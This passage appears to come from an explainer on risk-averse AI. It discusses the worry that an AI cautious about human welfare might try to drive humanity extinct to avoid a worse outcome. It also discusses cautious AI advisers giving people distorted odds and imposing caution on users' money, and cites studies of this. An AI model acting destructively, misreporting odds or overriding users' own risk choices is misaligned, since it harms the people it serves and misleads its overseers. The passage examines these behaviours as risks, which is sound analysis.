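The most serious danger arises if an AI is cautious about something people care about. Suppose it values only human welfare, which it can buy at a steady price, so that it is as cautious about welfare as about money. It would then give up an almost certain benefit, however large, to avoid a tiny chance of a terrible outcome. Thornley and MacAskill warn that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Pettigrew reaches the same conclusion, but here an agent could act on it. Thornley and MacAskill advise companies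 not to combine such caution with the goal of maximising welfare, and to aim for AIs that follow instructions within firm constraints.

### Advice from a cautious AI

An AI that never fought anyone could still affect the cosmic choice by advising the people who make it. Ouyang and colleagues found that the caution produced by alignment training also affected models' economic forecasts and persisted despite prompts meant to change it. A cautious AI adviser could therefore give people the wrong odds as well as recommend safer options, and they would find the wrong odds harder to notice than the cautious recommendations.

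Dhoot and colleagues found that the caution their Gemma models had learned carried over only weakly to decisions about a user's money. They scored the cautious answer as correct in those decisions too. But weak transfer is better for Thornley and MacAskill's proposal, because the AI should be cautious with its own wealth and follow the user's wishes about the user's money.

Matching a client's attitude to risk is a separate skill. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested whether models make choices that suit the risk attitudes of different kinds of people. The models did reasonably well in simple personalised cases but worse in more complex ones. A decision about the reachable universe would be far more complex than any of these. A client with no settled attitude to such a gamble might also adopt the adviser's.
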